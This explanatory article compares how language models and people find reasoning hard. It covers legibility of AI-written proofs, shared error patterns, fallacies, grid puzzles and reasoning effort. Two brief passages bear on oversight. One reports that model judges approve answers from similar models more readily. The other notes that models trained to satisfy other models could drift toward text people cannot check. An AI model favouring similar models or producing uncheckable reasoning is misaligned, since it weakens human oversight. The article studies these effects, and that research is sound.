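# Do language models and people find the same reasoning hard to follow?

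## What does it mean for a model and a person to find the same text hard?

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. People now use language models to answer questions, write software and prove theorems. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The text of those steps is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Models now produce traces and mathematical proofs that many people cannot follow, which may be because of how the texts are written or because of the limits of human readers. Giving the same texts and the same problems to other models is one way to find out.

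A recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a good test case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. He released it without a paper, as a formal proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it came to 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. One checking program accepted all of it in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

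Specialists know that the theorem is true but are still working out why. The communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain the new ideas. Within two days of the release, Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two smaller estimates, then reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses that it does not prove. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne speak on the proof.

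It is unclear whether other models have the same trouble with it. There are two relevant episodes, but neither gave a model and a mathematician the same test on the same passage. Models from three companies helped to write Rubinstein's guide, and it still has gaps. This might suggest that they had the same trouble, but a working draft can lack a step simply because nobody has written it up yet. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten Lean proof of about 76,000 lines. Cutting a text that far would seem to take some grasp of its structure, which is evidence the other way, although an editor can also delete a good deal of unused material without understanding the rest.

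### Lean, Mathlib and legibility

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results. Mathlib, the main shared library of formal mathematics written in Lean, has over two million lines and covers most of undergraduate mathematics and much of graduate school, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). Alpöge's proof is about eight times as long as Mathlib. The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to read the statement to judge whether it means what mathematicians intended.

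Reasoning traces have no such checker, and they serve a different purpose from a proof in a journal. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) explains that developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct final answers. A trace can therefore earn full reward even if nobody else can use it.

The writer of a text is the model or person that produced it, and the reader is the model or person that has to use or check it. Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow and check a text. For example, a page of Lean may be legible to a Lean programmer but opaque to a better mathematician who has never used the language.

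### Solving a problem and following a text

People often mix up two questions when they discuss whether models "think like people". One is whether models and people make the same mistakes when they solve a problem themselves. The other is whether they fail to follow the same text written by someone else.

People can sometimes check reasoning that they would struggle to produce. A student who often slips in long multiplication may still spot a slip in somebody else's working, and a mathematician who would never have found a proof can often check it. Rewriting also changes how hard a text is to follow, even though the problem stays the same. Sernau's version of the Riemann proof establishes the same five theorems as Alpöge's, with identical statements, in less than a two-hundredth of the length. The group also posted a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as long as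 the compact one, so extra length can evidently help a reader.

Researchers study mistakes by giving models and people the same questions and comparing which ones each gets wrong. Studying reading requires a text, a writer and at least two kinds of reader. Results from one kind of study do not carry over to the other, because models and people might fail on the same logic puzzles but get lost at different lines of a written solution.

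### How to measure a reader's difficulty

Researchers disagree about what legibility is. Roytburg and colleagues point out that Kirchner and colleagues (2024) defined it by how well a weak model could reject bad answers from a stronger one, while Emmons and colleagues (2025) asked whether a person could read and follow the trace, and used an AI judge to estimate this. One trace could pass the first test and fail the second, so it is safer to begin with what an experimenter can observe.

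The simplest test is to compare how often readers answer correctly with the text and without it. Roytburg and colleagues use a finer version. They cut a trace off at successive points, give the opening part to a weaker model and record whether that model reaches the right answer. The resulting score, which they call transfer utility, measures how much a partial trace helps. A trace consisting only of "the answer is 5" would let any reader answer correctly without following any reasoning, so they also computed their scores from only those openings in which the answer had not yet appeared.

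A second method is to plant an error in one step of a correct proof. The reader has to name the faulty step, and some proofs have to stay intact. Without these two requirements, a reader who rejected every proof would get a perfect score.

Experimenters can also ask a reader which earlier steps a given step relies on. If the proof is formal, they can check the answers against Lean's record of these links. Rubinstein reports that the five theorems depend on 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and results). An illustrated online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the same argument into fourteen components. A reader could know how the fourteen fit together without being able to follow any of them, so experimenters have to choose the level of detail before the test.

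Reusing a result is more demanding than checking it. The reader has to apply a lemma to a new case, or adapt the method when one assumption changes. Taylor's account of working with Lean suggests why reuse involves deeper understanding. When Taylor only wants to know that a theorem is correct, a model can write the Lean code with little human input. But Taylor thinks formalising a theorem by hand to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it, partly because the writer has to think about how others could reuse the code.

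The last measure is effort, meaning how long people take to read a text and how many tokens (words or fragments of words) models write before answering. Hours and tokens can't be compared directly, but an experimenter can check whether the passages that slow people down most are also the ones on which models write the most tokens. Low effort doesn't always mean that a text is easy, because a reader who never notices a problem also finishes quickly. High effort can come from length alone. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the prose version of Alpöge's argument has about 60,000 pages. At ten pages a day, a person would need more than sixteen years to read it, even if every page were easy.

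Asking readers whether they found a text clear is easy, but their answers are weak evidence, because a reader who misreads a step or fills a gap wrongly usually has no sign that anything went wrong. Mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives a two-line example. The Lean code states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. Anyone who remembers Fermat's Last Theorem would recognise the statement and call it clear, but it is false. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample.

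Models also tend to favor answers from models similar to themselves, which makes their approval less reliable. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge, without an answer key, whether other models' answers were right. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, approved 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, approval rose with the judge's similarity to the model it was judging, and some of this effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The judges were assessing correctness, but there is little reason to expect judgments of clarity to be less affected by similarity.

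A fluent rewrite doesn't show whether a model followed the argument either. theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed remarks on Mastodon that even experts found most of OpenAI's October papers hard to read, but that Claude produced a better-written version of one. Claude may have followed the argument or may only have improved the sentences. Planting an error in the paper before the rewrite would help to tell which, because a rewrite that kept the error would suggest that Claude had only improved the sentences.

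### Error agreement beyond chance

To compare mistakes, researchers need to know whether two respondents fail on the same items more often than their accuracies alone predict. Goel and colleagues start from error consistency, a statistic written as kappa that other researchers had designed to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people.

Suppose a model and a person each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their failures were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so by chance they would be both right or both wrong on 68%. Suppose that the observed figure is 80%. Kappa divides the excess over chance by the largest excess possible:

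kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The model fails ten questions that the person gets right, and the person fails ten that the model gets right. Both fail another ten, where chance predicts four. Kappa would be 1 if they failed the same twenty questions, 0 if they shared four failures, and −0.25 if they shared none. Kappa's correction for chance matters because high scorers agree on most questions whichever ones they get wrong. Two answerers with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions.

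Kappa counts two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ. On a question with four options, a model and a person who both choose at random among the three wrong options will pick the same one a third of the time. About three of the ten shared failures would therefore match by chance, and many more matches would suggest a shared mistake. Goel and colleagues propose a measure, CAPA, that counts only matching answers as agreement. In the example above, CAPA would be about 0.23 if a third of the shared failures fell on the same wrong option and about 0.42 if all of them did. CAPA normally uses the probability a model gives each option, but it also works with plain choices, which are usually all that a person provides.

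Even a clearly positive kappa can arise just because some questions are harder than others, which the chance formula doesn't account for. Suppose everyone gets half the questions on a test right, while on the other half the model and the person each succeed 60% of the time, independently. Both score 80% overall, and they match on 76% of the questions. This gives a kappa of 0.25, although their only similarity is that both do worse on the same half. A kappa between a model and a person therefore means little unless it is compared with the kappas between two people and between two models on the same questions. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

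### Differences in skill and knowledge

The main confound in this comparison is that readers differ in what they know and how well they reason. If a proof cites a theorem by name and then contains a long calculation, a beginner may fail because the theorem is unfamiliar, while a small model may know the theorem but fail to follow the calculation. They would get the same score even though they found different things hard.

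The same problem arises among models. Roytburg and colleagues warn that a trace can be coherent from line to line and still skip steps that only strong models can fill in. The important difference is then between strong and weak readers, and people may be either. The two main weak readers in their experiment were small models, with 3.8 billion and 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and neither was explicitly trained to write out reasoning. Comparing such models with mathematics professors would mostly measure the difference in skill.

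Experimenters can reduce the confound by matching models and people on accuracy before either has seen the text, and by testing separately whether each reader knows the definitions and background results that a reader needs but the text doesn't give. They can also test models and people ranging from weak to strong, and check whether a gap between the two persists at every level. Matching will never be exact, because a model and a person with the same total score can know quite different things.

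### Four possible outcomes

For any one text and any one pair of readers, there are four possible results.

| Result | A text that might produce it | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Hard for both | A proof with a missing step that neither reader can supply | The obstacle is in the text, or both readers lack the same knowledge |
| Hard for people only | A very long proof made of simple steps | Limits of human time and memory, or unfamiliar notation |
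| Hard for models only | An argument that leans on a diagram or on a convention taught in lectures | Knowledge or perception that people have and the model lacks |
| Hard for neither | A good textbook proof | Little by itself, though such texts are useful as controls |

The difference between the first two rows matters in practice. If the same texts are hard for both, an author could test a draft on a model to learn something about how people will fare with it. If many texts are hard for people only, a model's success with a draft is little evidence that people will follow it, and a model trained to satisfy other models could gradually come to write text that people can't check. The Riemann proof is clearly hard for people at present, but we don't yet know whether it belongs in the first row or the second. It may also change rows as mathematicians lecture on it and shorten it, so any finding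 about its row applies only to the version and readers tested.

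## Do models and people make the same mistakes in reasoning?

When models and people solve the same problems, they often make mistakes in the same places, and sometimes in the same way. The apparent similarity depends on what researchers compare. The most accurate models avoid many mistakes that people make, but their remaining mistakes can look more human than those of weaker models. The main experiments use everyday stories, logic problems and visual puzzles, so the results apply more to basic reasoning than to research mathematics.

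### Content effects

Psychologists noticed long before language models that people reason better about some topics than others, even when the logic is the same. In the 1960s Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver sees, for example, A, K, 4 and 7, and has to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The right choice is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, but most people leave out the 7. When later experimenters replaced the rule with one about who may drink alcohol, far more people solved the puzzle.

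In 1983 Jonathan Evans and colleagues found a similar effect in arguments with two premises and a conclusion. People accept an invalid argument more readily when they believe its conclusion. For example, "all roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly" sounds valid, but it isn't, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. This is a content effect, a change in answers that comes from what a problem is about when its logical form stays the same.

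Content effects also appear in arithmetic. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite an earlier finding that people who can state the rule for even numbers still often mistake 798 for an odd number. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave language models logic tests like those of Wason and Evans. The models of that time, like people, did better when a problem's content supported the logic.

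### Everyday cause and effect

Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan, psychologists at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, tested whether the same thing happens outside formal logic. They wrote 433 very short stories about everyday events, mostly involving a character named Ali. Each has a blank, and the solver picks the more likely of two ways to fill it. Some stories leave out the outcome, such as whether a glass breaks after Ali bumps a lamp. Others give the outcome and leave out the cause. In January 2025, 142 online workers answered 55 problems each, or about 18 answers per problem. The researchers gave the same problems to 46 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-5.2.

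People answered only 71% of the questions correctly. Small changes to a story greatly affected their answers, and usually the models' answers too. When the soup was on the stove and Ali turned on the stove, both people and models correctly answered that the soup would get warmer. When the soup was on the table instead, both often still chose "warmer", although nothing was heating it. In a follow-up that kept the story but changed the food, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew.

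Compass directions produced a similar result. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. People got 64% of these problems right when the landmark was distant, such as a city, and 58% when it was nearby, such as a painting. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting brings to mind a room, where people rarely think about compass points, while a city brings to mind the outdoors, where north obviously doesn't change when someone turns.

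The researchers sorted the problems into 22 groups, made up of outcome questions and cause questions in each of 11 categories. For models with public weights, they measured how strongly the model preferred the right option to the wrong one. Gemma-4-12b, a fairly small model from Google, matched people most closely. Across the 22 groups, its preference for the right option had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For instance, both people and the model did well when an action changed an object's state (people got 92% right) and worse when a similar action left the object unchanged (79%).

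The correlation of 0.89 overstates the resemblance for a typical model or a typical question. It comes from the model that best matched people, out of 46, and it compares averages over many problems. In the follow-up, which had 96 separate problems, the same model's correlation was 0.40. Another Google model, gemma-3-27b, disagreed sharply with people on some items. If one side of a seesaw holds a bowling ball and Ali puts a tennis ball on the other, the tennis ball's side stays up. About 88% of people got this right, but the model strongly favoured "goes down". When a painting was on Ali's left and Ali turned around, only half of the people realised that it was now on the right, while the model easily got this right.

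People also disagree with each other, so a fair comparison needs a human baseline. Studdiford and Lupyan compared how well gemma-4-12b predicted each person's answers with how well the average of the other people's answers did. In 15 of the 22 groups, the model did about as well as that average. So on many kinds of everyday problem, this model's answers are roughly as close to a given person's as other people's answers are.

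To check whether low human scores came from guessing or inattention, the researchers tested a second group and repeated the questions that people had missed. (The paper gives the size of this group as 70 in its results and 49 in its methods.) A wrong answer the first time raised the odds of a wrong answer the second time by a factor of 3.84. People also defended their wrong answers in writing, which pure guessing does not easily explain.

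However, repeating an answer doesn't prove that someone reasoned badly. A reader may assume that the stove in the soup story matters, because storytellers don't usually mention irrelevant details, and would assume the same thing again ten minutes later. Some of the official answers are also debatable. In one problem, a bowling ball is close to Ali, Ali throws it, and the answer key says it is still close. Fewer than 10% of people agreed. When a model gives the same answer as most people on a question like this, but the key differs, they may be interpreting the story the same way rather than making the same logical mistake.

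### What happens inside the models

Models and people could give similar answers for different reasons. A model might have a general understanding of compass directions that it sometimes fails to apply, or it might respond to familiar combinations of things, such as soup and stoves. Studdiford and Lupyan investigated this by changing some of the models' attention heads, which carry information from one word of the text to another, though they often call these heads neurons.

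They first wrote six variants of each problem. Three variants changed the relation that decides the answer, for example by putting the painting south of Ali instead of north. The other three changed only a detail that should make no difference, for example by replacing the painting with a mountain. They then ran the model on the original problem but replaced one head's output with its output on a variant, a technique called patching. A head was sensitive to the abstract relation if patching in its "south" output changed the model's answer a lot, and to content if patching in its "mountain" output did.

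The models had both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads. The researchers tried to predict human accuracy on each problem from the outputs of a few heads, using a simple statistical model fitted to all the other problems. The content-sensitive heads gave modestly better predictions than the abstraction-sensitive ones. After the researchers allowed for the problem's category, its phrasing and some basic word statistics, the content-sensitive heads explained 0.3 to 5 percentage points more of the variation in human accuracy.

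A head could predict human answers without affecting the model's own, so the researchers switched heads off by setting their outputs to zero. As they switched off the most content-sensitive heads, the model's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the most abstraction-sensitive heads reduced this similarity less than switching off heads at random. They found the same pattern when they combined results from 15 models, and again on the follow-up problems, where only the noun changed.

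Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that these models resemble people because they match patterns, and that people probably rely heavily on pattern matching too. The evidence is better for models than for people, since nobody can run this experiment on a human brain. But across the 15 models, switching off content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than switching off other heads did, so some of the lost resemblance may come from models getting worse at the task in general. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that both models and people can represent abstract relations, but claim that neither relies on them much in everyday problems.

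### The most accurate models match people less well

DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the everyday problems right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, compared with 71% for people. Both matched people less well than gemma-4-12b, which got only 61% right. According to Studdiford and Lupyan, the stronger models matched less well because they avoided mistakes that people often made. The best stand-in for a human reader may therefore be a model that is only moderately accurate.

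Part of the drop is probably because a model that gets nine problems in ten right makes few errors that could match human errors, whatever process produced them. The researchers also didn't examine the internals of DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.2, so it's unclear whether the results about attention heads apply to models this strong.

DeepSeek-R1 still showed some sign of difficulty with the same problems as people. It wrote longer reasoning traces on problems that people more often got wrong, even after controlling for the type of problem and another model's answers. A strong model may therefore reason at greater length on problems people find hard and still answer them correctly, so its final answers alone would not reveal the similarity.

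### Fallacies that a theory predicts

The everyday problems had only two options, so everyone who got one wrong gave the same wrong answer. The results show which problems are hard, but not whether a model and a person went wrong in the same way. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked open questions instead in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*. They used the erotetic theory of reasoning, a theory of how people draw conclusions ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"), to decide which wrong answers were human-like.

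One of the theory's standard examples is about a card game. Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In earlier research, about 60% of people said that it does. They were wrong, because John could have a queen and another player a jack while Sally also has a king.

According to the theory, people make this mistake because they treat the two alternatives in the first sentence as possible answers to a question. One alternative is that Mary has an ace and somebody has a king, and the other is that John has a queen and somebody has a jack. When people then learn that Sally has a king, they notice that this matches the first alternative, take that alternative as the answer and drop the other too early, so they conclude that Mary has an ace. They can recover by asking a further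 question, such as whether John might have the queen after all, because this brings back the alternative they dropped.

The theory is precise enough to run as a computer program, PyETR. Richardson and colleagues used it to generate 383 new problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. They gave the problems 12 mostly fanciful settings, so a model might have to work out whether "cosmic dust" is "transmuting". They asked 38 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, what followed from the premises, and told them that possibly nothing did. A smaller model translated each answer into logical notation. Software then checked whether the answer followed and, if not, whether it was the fallacy the theory predicted.

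The main result is that predicted fallacies tended to make up a larger share of wrong answers in models with higher scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.36. For the 19 models with estimates of training compute, the correlation between compute and the fallacy share was 0.49. Accuracy averaged about 41% and had almost exactly zero correlation with the Arena score, so higher-scoring models didn't get more of the problems right. Predicted fallacies also didn't clearly increase as a share of all answers, so the result applies only to the mix of errors.

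In this experiment, an answer counts as "human-like" if the theory predicts it. Richardson and colleagues didn't give the 383 problems to people, and although the theory has a good record on many classic problems, it could be wrong about some of these new ones. The sample prompts also told models to answer immediately, and reasoning models had a fairly small allowance for thinking. With more time, the models might have recovered from their mistakes in the way the theory describes.

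The researchers also tried reversing the order of the premises, which makes no difference in logic but does affect people. In one problem, the first premise was that either reality warping is matter-moving or precognition is space-bending. The second was that reality warping either is or isn't matter-moving, which is true whatever the facts are. Google's gemma-2-9b wrongly concluded that reality warping is matter-moving. When given a problem with the same logic but the premises reversed, it correctly drew no conclusion. Reversal turned between 20% and 88% of fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model. The researchers don't report repeating the questions in their original order, so some of these corrections may just be normal variation between attempts.

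### Do the two findings conflict?

In the everyday problems, the most accurate models were less like people. In the logic problems, a larger share of the more capable models' errors was human-like. These findings seem to conflict, but they come from different measurements and can both be true of the same model.

Suppose a weak model makes 40 mistakes on 100 questions, and 12 of them are typical human mistakes. A strong model makes 10 mistakes, of which 6 are typical. The number of typical mistakes has halved, but their share of all mistakes has doubled from 30% to 60%. The strong model would rate as more human on a measure of that share, but it could rate as less human on a measure of overall fit because it correctly answers so many questions that people get wrong.

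This only shows that the findings are compatible. It doesn't describe what happened in the logic experiment, where the stronger models were no more accurate than the weaker ones. Richardson and colleagues also used only problems that should provoke a fallacy, and they tested models from spring 2025 or earlier. A better test would give people and models the same open-ended problems, then compare which problems they get wrong and what wrong answers they give.

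### Wrong rules in visual puzzles

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues came close to doing this in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (November 2026). They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a public collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of grids that follow one hidden rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, cell by cell. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. People's most common wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red instead, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

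The idea behind the analysis was already in use in the 1970s, when researchers explained children's wrong answers in arithmetic as the result of a correct procedure with a small "bug" in it. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will calculate 52 − 38 as 26 and make the same kind of mistake in other subtractions, so researchers can work out the child's rule from the wrong answers.

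LeGris and colleagues automated this kind of analysis. They started with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. For each wrong answer, a Gemini model suggested changes to a few lines of the program that might reproduce that answer. They then ran each altered program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells on larger grids. In the example above, the altered program selects the rightmost shape instead of the odd one out. After the researchers excluded near-misses and blank or copied grids, the method found a program for 49% of the wrong answers from people and between 51% and 63% of those from models.

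The human answers came from an existing dataset with more than 1,700 participants. The model answers came from Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers ran at three levels of reasoning effort. To compare people and models directly, they used 56 puzzles on which people and all four model settings had made errors that the method could explain. These puzzles produced 144 errors from people and 667 from models.

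They then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors. The classifiers were given only the operations each altered program had gained or lost compared with the correct one. Given one human error and one model error on the same puzzle, the classifiers identified which was which 65% to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Human and model errors differ by this measure, but not by much. A classifier given more than counts of operations might separate them better.

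The result varied a lot between models. In the table, a classifier score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The share of wrong-feature errors is for the 56 shared puzzles. People solved about 60% of the puzzles on the first attempt.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Errors that used the wrong feature | Classifier score against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 64% | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 62% | 0.57–0.63 |
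| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 49% | 0.68–0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 43% | 0.74–0.77 |

The two settings that solved more puzzles than people also made the errors that were hardest to tell from human ones. This agrees with the finding about fallacies, and here the comparison uses real human answers. The trend isn't conclusive, because the weaker settings made many more errors, which gave their classifiers more training data. The classifier for GPT-OSS at low effort had 991 model errors, compared with 197 for Qwen.

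The most common error for people and for every model was choosing the right kind of transformation but basing it on the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape. This accounted for 45% of the human errors that the method could explain across a larger set of puzzles. Carrying out only some of the steps made up 12% of human errors and about 10% of GPT-OSS's. Applying the wrong kind of transformation, such as a reflection where the puzzle needs a rotation, made up 11% of human errors and 10% to 13% of GPT-OSS's.

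People and models also both tended to use rules simpler than the correct one. The models simplified most when they had the least time to think. At low effort, the programs that the method produced for GPT-OSS's wrong answers were 29% shorter than those it produced for correct answers, compared with 19% shorter at high effort.

Models more often added unnecessary arithmetic, such as doubling a number, while people more often forgot a single drawing or colouring step. People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles, even though they can make the same type of mistake. Across 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between human and model success rates was 0.30 to 0.34, well below the agreement among models.

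People and models also differ in how their errors relate to the order of the examples. When a person's wrong rule fitted only some of the examples, it was more likely to fit the first than the last. In the larger set of puzzles, 41% of these errors matched the first example or examples and 17% matched the last. On the 56 shared puzzles, only GPT-OSS at high effort showed a clear pattern of this kind, with 36% against 22%. Qwen's errors showed no consistent pattern, and those of GPT-OSS at medium effort tended to match the last examples.

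LeGris and colleagues don't explain why the effect is weaker in models. They suggest that people may form or check a rule one example at a time and stop once it seems good enough. Models may be less likely to stop after the first examples, but nobody has tested this. They also point out that puzzle designers tend to put simpler examples first, so a rule that misses a later exception will still fit the early ones. That could explain part of the human pattern, but it should affect models too. The gap may also be smaller than it appears on the shared puzzles. Across all the puzzles the models got wrong, GPT-OSS favoured the first examples at every level of effort, and only Qwen didn't. Shuffling the examples and retesting both groups would help settle the question.

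The comparison depends on Gemini models, which both proposed the altered programs and sorted them into types of error. If Gemini tends to assign certain types too often, people and models will look more alike than they are. To check for this, the researchers ran the method on 148 errors they had constructed, and it identified the right type in up to 76% of cases. The method also only replaces lines of the correct program, so it's likely to miss errors in which somebody invented a rule that was too complicated.

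### Are models just repeating human mistakes?

Models learn from text that people wrote, so they could have picked up their errors from us. If a model was trained on a famous puzzle along with the usual wrong answer, we learn little about how it reasons when it gets the puzzle wrong. The three experiments address this problem to different degrees.

The logic problems are the best protected against memorisation, because a program generated them and most of the settings are imaginary. A model can't have memorised the usual mistake in a problem about cosmic dust. Studdiford and Lupyan wrote their own stories and checked whether simple word statistics could explain the match between models and people. They measured how common each three-word sequence was and how hard each text was for GPT-2, an early language model, to predict. After they controlled for both, the models predicted human accuracy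 almost as well. They also considered whether some participants had used chatbots, which would make people look like models, but found no sign of a separate group whose answers followed a model's unusually closely.

The visual puzzles are the least protected against the possibility that models had already seen them in training. The puzzles and the human answers are both public, and LeGris and colleagues report no check for this. Seeing the solutions would mostly help a model get puzzles right, which might hide some difficulties it would otherwise share with people. Its errors could also look more human if it had seen people's wrong answers. But copying doesn't easily explain why GPT-OSS's rules became simpler when it had less time to think, because its training was the same at every level of effort.

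None of these controls rules out the possibility that models learn human habits of reasoning rather than particular answers. Stories in which somebody turns on a stove usually end with hot food, so a model trained on thousands of them may expect soup to get warmer when the stove is turned on, even if the soup is on the table. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models may have trained on more human reasoning that contains fallacies, or that training on human feedback may make models reason more like people.

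Where a model's mistakes come from matters a great deal for inferring that models and people think in the same way, because a good imitator could make human mistakes without reasoning as people do. Predicting which questions a model will get wrong doesn't require knowing their origin. One way to test whether a model learned a particular fallacy from human text would be to train two similar models, one on ordinary text and one on text without the fallacy, and see whether the second still commits it.

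## Are a model's difficulties closer to other models' or to people's?

Models may share some human habits of reasoning because they learn from text that people wrote. But they also learn from much of the same text as each other, so their difficulties might be more like other models' than like people's. Experiments suggest that people and models are moderately alike in which problems take them the most effort. But when models get a question wrong, they often make the same mistake as other models, and the most accurate models do this more. It's less clear whether two people would make the same mistake as often, because most researchers who studied models' shared errors didn't give people the same questions.

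### Response times and reasoning traces

One way to compare difficulty is to measure effort. Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave the same problems to people and reasoning models. They timed the people but counted the tokens in the models' reasoning traces, because a model's speed depends more on the computer running it than on how much reasoning it does (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

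*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces with people's response times on seven types of problem: sums in digits, sums in words, syllogisms, judgments about whether statements are consistent, puzzles about relations, everyday questions of cause and effect, and ARC grid puzzles. Arithmetic took both people and models the least effort, and ARC took the most. The correlation between trace length and response time averaged 0.57 within each type, and was 0.97 across the averages for the seven types.

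The 0.97 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only seven points and the problem types differ in more than how much thought they need. For example, people have to colour an ARC grid cell by cell, so part of their response time is spent entering the answer. The 0.57 correlation is more informative because it compares problems of the same type, but it leaves about two thirds of the variation in response times unexplained.

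Some of the correlation could also come from question length, since a longer question takes a person longer to read and may give a model more to write about. Arthur checked for this in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), using 160 questions about very short stories. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The solver chooses whether the better explanation is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that Alec's phone rang during a performance. The correct answer is the phone. Each of 120 people answered 40 questions, and eight models answered all 160.

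Question length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with response time. After Arthur controlled for it, the correlation between trace length and response time ranged from 0.20 to 0.55, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model and wrote out its steps only because it was prompted to, had the lowest correlation. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.33, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that training a model to reason makes its effort more human-like. For GPT-OSS-20B, averaging trace length over 25 attempts with more random output raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, so a single attempt may understate the similarity.

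People also did badly on the questions that models got wrong. They answered 79% of all questions correctly but only 48% of those that DeepSeek-R1 missed, which is slightly worse than guessing. The share of models that answered a question correctly correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did. Arthur takes this as evidence that the models were reasoning about the stories rather than remembering the answers. But if most people and most models reject the official answer, that answer may be wrong or debatable.

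The link between the length of a model's reasoning trace and the time people take also appears outside puzzles. *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation* (Davidson, 2025) found it in three leading models on a content moderation task.

### Does a longer trace mean more effort?

Critics of de Varda and colleagues doubt that trace length measures effort. Hu and Wang describe an experiment in which Vankov and colleagues changed GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning-effort setting and saw almost no difference in accuracy on five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for sums as easy as 2 + 2. Vankov and colleagues concluded that the model may just have learned in training to write long traces. Another critic, Dujmović, argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues replied that their claim was about behaviour and did not depend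 on people and models using the same mechanism.

Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on all the task types except ARC. The correlation across the six types was about 0.89 at every setting. They interpret this as a sign that the similarity is stable. But the settings barely changed the length of the traces on arithmetic and changed it only modestly elsewhere, so the result is little evidence that the similarity would hold if the length changed more.

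Their arithmetic results are better evidence against the idea that the models just have a habit of writing at length. They compared easier and harder sums, such as sums of two numbers and of three, or sums without and with carrying. The models wrote more on the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons, though these were 16 comparisons repeated at three similar settings. People took reliably longer on sums with carrying when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's traces showed the same pattern, which a general habit of writing at length wouldn't easily explain.

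How developers train a model also seems to affect how closely its effort matches people's. Hu and Wang cite earlier work on smaller models that had learned to imitate a reasoning model's traces. The smaller models picked up the style of the traces, but their effort had an average correlation of only 0.34 with people's, compared with 0.64 for the original model.

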